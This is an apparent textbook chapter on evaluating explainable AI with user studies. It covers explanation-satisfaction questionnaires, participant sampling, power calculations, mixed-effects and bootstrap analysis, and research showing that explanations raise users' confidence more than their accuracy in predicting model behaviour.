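Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) introduced the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* to measure how well an explanation gives a particular user a causal understanding of a result. They modeled its ten statements on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire that designers still use to test all kinds of products. The statements cover, for example, whether the data included the relevant causal factors, whether the explanations helped the user understand causality and whether the user could manage without support. Users rate each statement, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. The lowest rating is 1, so the score can't fall below 0.2.

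The paper that introduced the System Causability Scale reports only one trial of it, an illustration in which one doctor gave a heart disease risk calculator a score of 0.86. The scale is based on the System Usability Scale, which has a long record of reliable use, but that record doesn't show that the new scale is reliable, because its statements are different. Some of the statements also don't suit every explanation. One is about changing the level of detail on demand, and a clerk with a printed chart would have to disagree with it however good the chart was.

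Attanasio and Mortezapour translated this scale into Italian and had 15 experts judge it. They removed the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, which had a content validity ratio of only 0.08. Five students then thought aloud while answering, to reveal confusing wording. The researchers did not test the reliability of the new version and recommend caution until someone does.

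In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a larger study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with suggestions from a virtual agent. The agent's suggestion was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Seven groups got different kinds of explanation, all written by the researchers, and an eighth group got none. Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements about transparency, usability and simulatability from 1 to 7. Silva and colleagues had adapted many of these statements from the two scales above.

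Silva and colleagues found that the questionnaire ratings correlated 0.56 with trust in the agent, 0.43 with its perceived social competence, and 0.15 with the number of questions people answered correctly. They take the first two correlations as support for the questionnaire because trust and social competence were measured with established scales. But people gave all these ratings in one sitting, so a halo effect could produce the same correlations. Trust is also an unreliable standard for validation, since trust ratings can reverse from one task to another.

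The correlation with correct answers is more informative because it involves something other than ratings, but it is small, corresponding to about 2% of the variation. The answers were also people's own, given with the agent's help. Nobody had to predict what the agent would suggest, so we don't know whether people who said they could repeat the agent's steps were able to.

Another reason for doubt is that people who received no explanations were still fairly positive about "the explanations". Their average score was 158 out of a possible 210, higher than the 145 from people who saw the agent's probability for each answer. The group without explanations may have been rating the agent's suggestions or the experience as a whole.

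Silva and colleagues also produced a 14-statement version, whose three parts had alphas of 0.81 to 0.83. They selected the statements using the same data and left validation to future work.

Wijekoon and colleagues designed their 18 statements for longer exchanges in which a person gets several explanations, for example from a chatbot. They had 13 experts judge the draft statements and then tested the scale on 238 people. Each person rated either a good version of a system or one that the researchers had deliberately made worse by making its explanations less varied and less suited to the user's needs and knowledge. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. Thirty-five people rated the same system again four weeks later, and their two scores correlated at 0.76. Alpha can't measure this kind of stability over time, which is called test-retest reliability.

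| Questionnaire | Statements | What its authors tested it against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8, rated 1–5 | Judgments of 35 experts; 8 people's ratings of good and bad explanations | Very small test with users |
| System Causability Scale | 10, rated 1–5 | One doctor's ratings of one risk calculator, as an illustration | No reliability or validity test in the original paper |
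| Georgia Tech questionnaire | 30, rated 1–7 | Trust, social competence and correct answers of 286 people | Ratings came after feedback; short version not validated |
| XEQ Scale | 18, rated 1–5 | Judgments of 13 experts; 238 people's ratings of good and poor systems; 35 repeat ratings | Only two systems; no comparison with existing scales |

None of these studies compared the ratings with scores on a prediction test. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale suits a single explanation because it is short and its results are easy to compare with other work. The XEQ Scale has better supporting evidence and suits a system that people use for longer.

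Newer scales measure narrower judgments. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) measures separately whether people understand an input, such as a debt ratio, and whether they think it makes sense for the model to use it. The two parts correlated at 0.53 for numerical inputs and 0.66 for categorical ones, so people distinguished between them to some extent. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a scale that measures how predictable a system seems to its users, the self-rated counterpart of simulatability.

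### The case for measuring satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues offer their scale as a measure of satisfaction, not of knowledge. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help people form a good mental model, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Testing this requires a separate measure for each step. If participants are satisfied with an explanation but predict the system's behavior badly, the explanation has satisfied them without giving them a good mental model. A researcher who measured only satisfaction or only prediction couldn't detect this. *Measures for explainable AI* also warns that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is fragmentary or wrong.

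Satisfaction also matters in its own right, because people may ignore an explanation they find tiresome or avoid the system altogether. A prediction test won't reveal this, since researchers pay participants to read the explanation. Low usefulness ratings give some warning.

Scores calculated from the model can't replace satisfaction ratings. Wijekoon and colleagues point out that whether an explanation is satisfactory depends on what the person already knows about the subject and about AI, which such scores leave out. Differences in prior knowledge also make ratings harder to interpret. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who consider satisfaction ratings more useful from experts than from lay people, whose satisfaction may not reflect the quality of the explanation.

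Ratings of specific qualities can also suggest what to fix. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios. Satisfaction was high when they found the explanation feasible, consistent, complete and trustworthy, and neither too simple nor too complex. A bank might conclude that applicants dislike being told they would have got the loan with double the income, because that change isn't feasible. But the same people rated both satisfaction and the other qualities, so a halo effect may account for part of the pattern.

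### Common mistakes

Many researchers write a single question of their own. Suh and colleagues, for example, came across a yes-or-no question about whether something is "explainable". One answer is a noisy measure. If the average correlation between statements is 0.43, the formula above gives a reliability of 0.86 for eight statements but only 0.43 for one. Silva and colleagues asked single questions about understanding and agreement during the task, but left the results out of the main part of their paper because single questions are noisy.

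Changing an established scale causes a less obvious problem. Hoffman and colleagues left a gap in each statement for the system's name, and filling it in is harmless, but recent studies have changed more than that. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) rewrote all eight statements to be about "the trained model". *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used the seven-statement version with seven answer options instead of five, and credited it to a different framework. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) kept eight statements and five options but changed the labels, and reported an alpha of 0.746.

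Any of these versions may work well, but their total scores can't be compared, and tests of the original scale don't automatically apply to them. For researchers who need different wording, recalculating alpha is worthwhile but not enough. They can also have a few people think aloud while answering, as Attanasio and Mortezapour did, and then check in a pilot study that a good explanation gets higher ratings than a deliberately bad one.

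Researchers should hand out the satisfaction scale after the last test question and before they reveal any results. Silva and colleagues showed participants the correct answer and their running score after every question, and collected the ratings at the end. Someone who has just seen a score of 12 out of 14 may give the explanations some of the credit, and that alone could produce a small correlation between ratings and correct answers. If participants need feedback to learn the task, every group should get the same amount.

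Participants who saw no explanation can't sensibly rate one. Researchers can use satisfaction scales to compare two explanations, but to compare an explanation with no explanation, they need to have participants rate statements about the system itself or take a test with right and wrong answers.

The most serious mistake is to report satisfaction as understanding. This is easy to do because the scale starts with a statement about understanding, but the total score also includes opinions about detail, usefulness and trust. In several experiments, ratings rose while prediction accuracy did not.

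Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then instructed a language model to explain its verdicts with the same kinds of clues, such as exaggerated praise. A further prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". Participants preferred these explanations to highlighted words. The explanations matched how people already judge reviews, so their high ratings are good evidence that they were plausible, but not that participants understood the system.

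## Choosing participants, sample size and analysis

A well-designed test can still mislead if the wrong people or too few people take it, or if the researcher mistakes chance for an effect. A bank testing whether a chart helps its clerks predict the loan model's output has to make most of its choices about participants, sample size and analysis before it tests anyone.

### Lay people or experts

The bank can test its own clerks or recruit people online. Rong and colleagues found that studies with separate groups used about 350 people on average when the task required no expertise. Experts are much scarcer, and two medical studies in the same review had 14 medical professionals and five radiologists, respectively.

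Lay people and experts may respond differently to an explanation, though. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance and made experts' performance worse, so testing lay people can lead to the wrong conclusion about experts. The opposite mistake is to test a system for bank customers on computer science students, who may already know how to read its explanations. Hase and Bansal required a course in computer science or statistics because their explanations involved conditional probabilities, so we can learn little from their results about customers without that background.

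Lay people also need a task they can do, so researchers sometimes invent one. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments in which participants worked out what food or medicine would suit an alien. Participants have no prior knowledge about aliens, which gives the researcher more control, but the results may not hold for real applications.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies. Of these, 152 were aimed only at lay users and 14 only at domain experts such as clinicians or lawyers. In 107 of the 152 lay studies, they found no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. A crowdworker who programs for a living may already have seen many heat maps, and researchers could find this out with a single question.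 Yet 84 of those 107 papers drew conclusions about users or people in general.

Nationality may matter too. In a second review, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, the same two researchers cite psychological evidence that people in individualist and collectivist countries tend to explain things differently, and argue that explainable AI research overlooks this. A paper should at least name the country its participants came from.

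### Screening, pay and attention checks

People who misunderstand the task add noise, so most researchers check comprehension first, although a stricter check narrows the group to which the results apply. Hase and Bansal turned away two students with low scores on a screening test and dropped another who finished implausibly fast.

The timing of the check matters more than its difficulty. Suppose half of all clerks predict 80% of the model's outputs correctly and the other half 50%, for an average of 65%, and that the chart makes no difference. The bank assigns 100 clerks to each group, then gives the chart group a quiz on reading the chart. If 30 of the 50 weaker clerks fail and leave, the remaining 70 clerks will average 71%. The chart will appear to have raised accuracy by 6 points, but only because the quiz removed weaker clerks. To avoid this, researchers can screen everyone on the task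 before assigning them to groups, or keep everyone they assigned in the main analysis.

Pay affects how carefully people work. With a flat fee, participants earn more per hour by rushing. A small bonus for each correct prediction encourages care, although it may make participants try harder than clerks would on an ordinary day. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for a credit limit model, is a reasonable example. It paid participants $6.10 for what a pilot suggested would be 15 minutes of work, or $24.40 an hour. It recruited 320 people on Prolific who had approval ratings of at least 95% from earlier work, and dropped only four for failing attention checks.

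An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as "Select 'refuse' for this applicant." It catches people who click without reading, but not people who read carefully and misunderstand. Researchers should decide in advance how many failed checks will exclude a participant, or they may be tempted to choose the rule that gives the better result.

### The same people or separate groups

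About 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed used a separate group for each condition, 30% put the same people through every condition, and 15% combined the two.

Testing the same people in every condition requires far fewer participants, because each person is compared with themselves and differences in ability cancel out. This makes the design attractive for studies with experts. However, one condition can affect how people respond in the next, and randomizing the order may not cancel out this carryover.

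Carryover also limits how later researchers can use the results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of many experiments on decision tasks but left out 47 reports because the same people had received more than one kind of support. Separate groups are safer when an explanation teaches something lasting.

One group should get no explanation. Of the 235 reports that met Haag's criteria on topic, Haag excluded 82 (35%) because they lacked a suitable control group, meaning people who had no help or only the AI's advice. The share without such a group may be higher, since Haag gives only one reason for excluding each report.

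Random assignment makes separate groups comparable, but only on average. If clerks' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points, the average accuracy of two random groups of four can easily differ by 7 or 8 points before anyone sees a chart. With two groups of 110, the difference will usually be only 1 or 2 points.

Hase and Bansal assigned students at random until each of their ten combinations of method and dataset had at least three full tests, then gave all remaining students the Composite method. If students who signed up late differed from the early ones, that could affect the Composite results. Subtracting each student's first-round score removes differences in starting ability, but not in how quickly students learn.

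Many researchers don't report how they assigned people. Missing information about this was a major concern in the 33 studies that Haag analyzed.

### Registering the analysis in advance

To preregister a study, researchers submit a dated plan with their hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and sample size to a public website before they collect data. A researcher with four measures, three ways of scoring them and two exclusion rules can run 24 different analyses, and one of them may well suggest that the explanation helps even if it does nothing. Readers can't tell whether this happened unless they know which analysis the researcher had planned.

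Writing the plan takes time, and researchers rarely foresee everything, but they may depart from the plan if they say so. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a paper on how people perceive distant policy risks, is a good model for explanation studies. Its plans stated the number of people per group, the effect the researchers could detect and the cutoffs for classifying participants. The paper labels additional analyses as exploratory and lists departures from the plans.

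### How many people a study needs

A study can find an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Researchers usually set the significance level, which is the risk of the first mistake, at 5%. They usually aim for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose the bank expects the chart to raise accuracy from 65% to 70%. If every prediction came from a different person, it would need:

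responses per group = 7.85 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,374

The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. The part in brackets measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary, and 0.05 is the difference the bank wants to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of this difference, a study needs four times as many responses to detect a difference half as large.

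If each clerk makes 32 predictions, 43 clerks would supply 1,374 responses, but that would be too few. A clerk who is good at the task tends to do well on all 32 predictions, so the 32nd adds less information than a first prediction from someone new. The within-person correlation measures how much more alike one person's answers are than answers from different people. A value of 0.05 sounds negligible, but at 65% accuracy it corresponds to the 11-point standard deviation between clerks in the earlier example. The design effect converts this correlation into the number of extra responses needed:

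design effect = 1 + (predictions per person − 1) × within-person correlation = 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55

The bank therefore needs 1,374 × 2.55 ÷ 32 ≈ 110 clerks per group. Some software applies a correction that raises this to 113, so 115 per group would be a sensible target, with a few more to allow for exclusions.

| Predictions per person | Design effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.35 | 232 |
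| 16 | 1.75 | 151 |
| 32 | 2.55 | 110 |
| 64 | 4.15 | 90 |

Lengthening the test from 32 to 64 predictions would reduce the sample by only 20 people per group, and tired participants may answer the last questions carelessly. The bank would need at least 69 people per group however long the test was. It should also estimate the within-person correlation from a pilot, because a value of 0.10 would raise the requirement for a 32-prediction test from 110 people per group to 177.

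If each clerk made 32 predictions with the chart and 32 without it, about 41 clerks in total would be enough instead of 220. This assumes that the chart helps everyone equally and that nothing carries over from one condition to the other.

Few researchers report a power analysis. Peters and Carman found that 194 of the 220 papers they reviewed gave no reason for the sample size, and that 111 of the 126 purely quantitative papers reported no power analysis. Some researchers may have done one without mentioning it, but Peters and Carman doubt this, since reporting it would have strengthened the papers.

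*Explanation Navigator* calculated its sample size in advance, assuming a "medium" effect, and arrived at 53 people per condition. By convention, a medium difference between two groups is half a standard deviation. In the bank's 32-item test, clerks' scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so a medium effect would be a gain of 6 or 7 points. That may be optimistic for many explanations. The plans for *The As-If Machine* assumed an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, less than half as large, and required 300 people per group. Researchers who assume a medium effect should convert it to percentage points and check whether earlier studies make such a gain likely.

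Interview studies need a different justification for their sample size. Researchers usually stop recruiting when new participants no longer add new ideas, a point they call saturation. None of the 27 qualitative papers that Peters and Carman reviewed justified its sample size. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) mentions eight qualitative studies of lay users with a median of 11 participants. Eleven people are too few to estimate how common a misconception is.

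### Test items are a sample too

The bank wants to know whether the chart helps with loan applications in general, not just with the 32 in the test. Those 32 are a sample of applications, just as the participants are a sample of clerks. If the chart happens to be especially clear for those 32, it will help every clerk in the test and the result will look solid, but the chart may help less with other applications, and testing more clerks would not reveal this.

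Suppose the average gain from the chart is 5 points, but the gain varies between applications with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 110 clerks per group, the standard error from sampling clerks is about 1.8 points. The standard error from sampling 32 applications is 20 ÷ √32 = 3.5 points, and recruiting more clerks does not reduce it. The combined standard error is about 4 points, so the study would have 80% power only for gains of about 11 points or more.

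To solve most of this problem without lengthening the test, the bank can prepare 320 applications and give each clerk a random 32 of them. The uncertainty from applications then falls to 1.1 points, and the study can detect gains of about 6 points.

*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar, recommends analyzing performance question by question because questions differ in difficulty. This is a good way to find where an explanation helps or misleads. But 32 separate significance tests would probably produce one or two false positives, so the main conclusion should come from a single analysis of all the answers.

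### Mixed-effects models and the block bootstrap

If 110 clerks give 32 answers each, an ordinary test that treats the 3,520 answers as coming from separate people will make the results look far more certain than they are. The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per clerk and compare those scores. This accounts for differences between clerks but ignores differences between applications.

A mixed-effects model accounts for both. It estimates how several things jointly affect the chance of a correct prediction:

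log-odds of a correct prediction = average + explanation effect + this person's ability + this application's easiness

The model uses a single explanation effect for everyone, which is what the researcher wants to estimate. It treats the abilities and the easiness values as random draws from two bell curves and estimates each curve's width. If clerks differ a lot, the estimate of the explanation effect becomes less certain.

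The results are expressed as odds ratios. For example, a rise from 65% to 70% increases the odds from 1.86 to 2.33, an odds ratio of 1.26. Researchers should convert odds ratios back into percentage points, since few readers can judge the size of an effect from an odds ratio.

The formula above assumes that the chart helps equally on every application. If it doesn't, the model will understate the uncertainty in the estimated effect. Researchers should therefore also let the explanation effect vary between applications and, if the same people saw both conditions, between people. Such models work well when some answers are missing or when people saw different items. With only a few people, though, the software may be unable to estimate all these quantities.

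Hase and Bansal used a block bootstrap for their main comparisons. It makes fewer assumptions and uses the collected data to imitate repeating the study:

1. Draw as many participants as the condition had, at random. The same person can come up twice, and another may not come up at all.
2. Draw the test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the explanation effect from these people's answers to these items.
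4. Repeat thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

"Block" means that a person's answers are drawn together, not one by one. If the effect changes a lot depending on which people are drawn, the interval will rightly be wide.

Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when they are based on only a few people. Hase and Bansal's 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four tests for each, and the bootstrap can draw only 35 different sets from four people. Their published intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty in their results.

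### What Hase and Bansal's study could detect

In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME's gain on the income data was 11.25 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 8.83 points, so the standard error was 8.83 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 4.5 points. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have 80% power to detect it, which here means nearly 13 points. To reliably detect a gain of 5 points, the study would have needed about six times as many people and items.

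If LIME's true gain were 5 points, a study this size would find a significant effect only about one time in five. Any significant estimate of the gain would also be too high, because only estimates of about 9 points or more would count as significant. Significant results from small studies therefore tend to overstate the effect, and anyone planning a follow-up study should assume a gain well below 11 points.

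Another reason for caution is that Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and report two significant results, which is not much more than chance could produce. If no explanation had any effect, we would expect one of the 20 p-values to fall below .05 by chance. If the comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such result and a 26% chance of at least two. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the same responses appear in both tables and so the comparisons aren't independent.

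The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives .05 ÷ 20 = .0025. The p-values were .014 for LIME on the income data and .032 for Prototype on the counterfactual test, so neither result is significant after the correction. A count of 20 may be too many, since the tables overlap. Counting only the five methods on the income data raises the threshold to .01, but LIME's p-value is still slightly above it.

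Correcting for many comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. With 20 comparisons, a study needs almost twice as many people to keep 80% power for each one. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison in their registered plan and presenting the rest as exploratory.

### No significant effect and no effect

A result that isn't significant can mean that the explanation does nothing or that the study was too small to tell. On the income data, the Composite method changed accuracy by only 0.33 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +11 points, so the method might be very helpful or quite harmful.

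To support a claim of no effect, researchers have to state the smallest effect that would matter. The bank might decide that a chart that changes accuracy by less than 5 points isn't worth its space on the screen. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss of 5 points or more. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and checks whether all of it lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

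| Result | Estimated effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large study (invented) | +1 | 1.5 | −1.5 to +3.5 | No effect large enough to matter |
| Small study (invented) | +1 | 4.5 | −6.4 to +8.4 | Can't tell |
| Composite, income data | +0.33 | 5.3 | −8.3 to +9.0 | Can't tell |

None of the three effects is significant, but only the large study supports a claim that the explanation makes no practical difference. To have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion when the chart truly has no effect, the bank would need about 125 clerks per group, slightly more than it needs to detect a 5-point gain.

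Researchers have to set the limit before they see the data. Otherwise they could choose 10 points after finding an interval that ends at 9, and the Composite method would pass. The limit should also depend on what the system is used for, because a 5-point gain may be trivial for film recommendations but important for loans.

Even experts on study quality can read too much into a non-significant result. Peters and Carman found no significant difference in sample size between quantitative papers that drew broad conclusions and those that drew narrow ones (p = .061), and took this as a sign that many of the broad conclusions lacked support. But the correlation between broad conclusions and larger samples was 0.17, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.34, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a moderate one. When they excluded papers without peer review, the papers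 with broad conclusions did have significantly larger samples (p = .027). Their counts of missing justifications don't depend on this comparison.

### Whether weaker studies report larger effects

Haag used a standard checklist to rate the risk of bias in 33 studies of decision tasks. The checklist covers how researchers assigned participants, whom they excluded and whether they reported results selectively. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The ratings were lenient about preregistration because it is still uncommon in many fields, so a study without a registered plan could still count as low risk.

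Haag then compared the benefit of adding explanations to an AI's advice at each level of risk. The benefit was 0.05 standard deviations in low-risk studies (not significant), 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The three levels differed significantly (p = .02). We would expect this pattern if careless methods inflate the apparent benefit of explanations.

The evidence isn't conclusive. The highest figure rests on at most four studies, and those may also differ in their tasks or participants. When Haag compared people who had AI advice with explanations to people with no help, the low-risk studies showed the larger benefit, but the difference was not significant. Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, so the pattern may not hold for prediction tests. Repeating some of the high-risk studies with better methods would help settle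 the question, but Nava Tintarev, a speaker at Stumpf and colleagues' seminar, pointed out that researchers have replicated few explainable AI studies.

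## When confidence rises and accuracy does not

An explanation can make people much more confident in their predictions of a model's behavior without making those predictions noticeably better. Hong and Roth (2026) measured both confidence and accuracy in a counterfactual test of GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers were university students. Most used language models often, but only two knew much about explainable AI. In each trial, a participant read a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The participant rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, and wrote a sentence or two about how they had reached the prediction. Everyone had to choose yes or no, and Hong and Roth told them to predict what "the robot" would answer even if they thought that answer was wrong. In the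 second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The test used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. Language models wrote three of the seven freely, and the other four changed the original question in a set way.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change in points |
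|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changes an assumption ("If global sea level were 4,000 meters higher…") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces a key term ("a car" becomes "a sports car") | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changes a quantity word ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% | +2 |
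| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

The seven figures with explanations actually average 63.6%, so the overall change may be 2.1 points. Participants did worst when the follow-up question changed an assumption. They scored 36% without explanations and 40% with them, while guessing would have scored 50%.

Hong and Roth call the improvement "modest and uneven" but still conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model's behavior. Their data are too few to support this. Each type of follow-up had 100 judgements, which makes 700 per phase. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the change would be:

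standard error = √(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. For a single type of follow-up, the interval is at least 10 points either way, so the differences between types could also be due to chance. The study would have needed about 9,200 independent judgements per phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

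The judgements weren't really independent, because each person made about 25 per phase. This could widen the interval, though comparing people with themselves could narrow it. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their small sample limits what they can say about small effects.

The 1.17-point rise in confidence is too large to be chance. Ratings from 1 to 5 can have a standard deviation of at most 2, so with 700 independent ratings per phase, the 95% margin of error for the rise would be at most about 0.2 points. Even if we counted only one rating per person, the margin would be at most about 1.05 points, which is still smaller than the rise.

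We can't attribute the whole rise to the explanations, because no group went through both phases without them, and people may feel surer the second time anyway. The wording of the question may also have contributed. Hong and Roth asked how confident people were that they could "reason about" the robot's answer, and encouraged them to quote the explanation in their written reasons. Someone with an explanation to quote has something to reason from, even if it leads to the wrong prediction.

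Participants' written responses give some idea of how this happens. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The comparison was persuasive but didn't determine GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Explanations helped more when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. Some participants noticed when an explanation didn't cover the changed condition. One wrote that they weren't sure whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.

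### Why an explanation can feel like understanding

The bank clerk can read a chart of missed payments and income in a few seconds, partly because it leaves out how much income makes up for a missed payment. It's natural to mistake this ease of reading, or fluency, for an understanding of the model.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) offers some evidence that confidence can rise when accuracy does not. The researchers tested separately whether people understood what an explanation stated and what it left unspecified. People found explanations easiest to understand when they did well on the stated information and badly on the unspecified information. Their ratings therefore seem to have reflected what the explanation stated, not what they could correctly conclude about the rest of the model.

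People often infer more from an explanation than it supports. *Explanation Navigator* describes how users draw conclusions about the whole model from an explanation of a single decision. For example, a clerk who sees missed payments at the top of one applicant's chart may conclude that they are the most important factor for every applicant.

Psychologists have found the same kind of overconfidence with everyday objects. People overrate how well they can explain a mechanism until they try, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, explain them or answer questions about them, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories.

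Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons people overestimate how well they understand a system. People mistake being able to name the parts for knowing how the parts work together, and they overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone asked for the capital of France knows whether they have an answer, but a clerk asked how the loan model works could stop after "missed payments and income" or go on for an hour. Most people also have little practice at explaining complicated things, so they rarely discover the gaps in their understanding.

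*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, notes that learners, too, often misjudge how much they have learned and what helps them learn. Beginners may be especially prone to such misjudgments. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another review, describes a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to experience illusory satisfaction.

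Language models might make the illusion worse. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) cites experiments in which searching the internet for explanations increased the illusion, and reports that using ChatGPT does too. That work is about people's understanding of the topics they ask about, not of ChatGPT, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations of a model.

### Testing the illusion on a loan model

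Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether feature attributions produce the illusion. Participants acted as private lenders on a crowd lending site. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. Red and blue shading, based on the widely used feature attribution method SHAP, marked the details that raised or lowered each estimate. Participants could load more requests and try out imaginary applicants.

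Chromik and colleagues studied 40 people on video calls with a moderator and 107 crowdworkers who took part alone. Participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They were told that 1 meant they could name the features the model used, 4 meant they understood which features mattered more, and 7 meant they also knew how much each value mattered and how the features interacted.

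| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| After studying the estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's estimate, and in two they chose which of three requests had the highest or lowest estimated risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowdworkers 2.66, both significantly better than guessing but still low.

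People got about five of the eight test questions wrong, but taking the test did not significantly lower either group's ratings of how well they understood the model. Ratings fell only after people saw their results, when 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowdworkers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

Writing an explanation, the usual remedy for the illusion, worked only in the moderated group, whose members spent an average of 11 minutes on it. The crowdworkers spent 7 minutes and hardly changed their ratings. During the test, they were also more confident than the moderated group, although their answers were further from the model's estimates.

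Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the overconfidence came from. People built simple rules from a few striking cases. They concluded, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, without noticing that another feature also affected the estimates. Some assumed that a feature always affected risk in the same direction, for example that more dependents always meant more risk, and called the model illogical when its estimates didn't fit.

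The results fit the illusion, but the ratings and the test didn't measure exactly the same thing. A participant who rated their understanding 4 claimed only to know which features mattered more than others, and someone could know that without being able to place an estimate within 20 percentage points. Some of the later drop in ratings may also reflect disappointment with a low score. Crowdworkers with five correct answers tended to lower their ratings, although five is far more than expected from guessing.

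Chromik and colleagues also can't show that the explanations caused the overconfidence. Crowdworkers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations. Their ratings rose to 4.75 afterward, but by then they had also spent more time with the loan requests, which might have raised the ratings without explanations. Nobody took the prediction test before seeing the explanations, so the study can't measure whether they changed accuracy.

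### Confidence in the model's answers

"The model will refuse her" and "the model is right to refuse her" are different claims, and the clerk can be confident about one and not the other. Hong and Roth, and Chromik and colleagues, studied the first kind of claim, which is about understanding the model. Two other studies often discussed alongside them concern the second kind, which is about trusting its answer.

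*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, with people who see only one answer looking for reasons to accept it.

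Kim and colleagues designed their main task to reduce this bias. Participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. Many of the images showed birds that only an expert could identify, and the names of the predicted classes were hidden, so participants had to rely on the explanations. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations probably carried some information, but not enough to rely on.

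*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes this study for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine-grained scales, which it considers unreliable. It also objects that Kim and colleagues sorted the prototypes in the explanations by class and left out the model's scores for them, although many prototype-based models don't work class by class. They had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. The 60% figure may therefore not hold for the full explanations, although those might have been harder to use.

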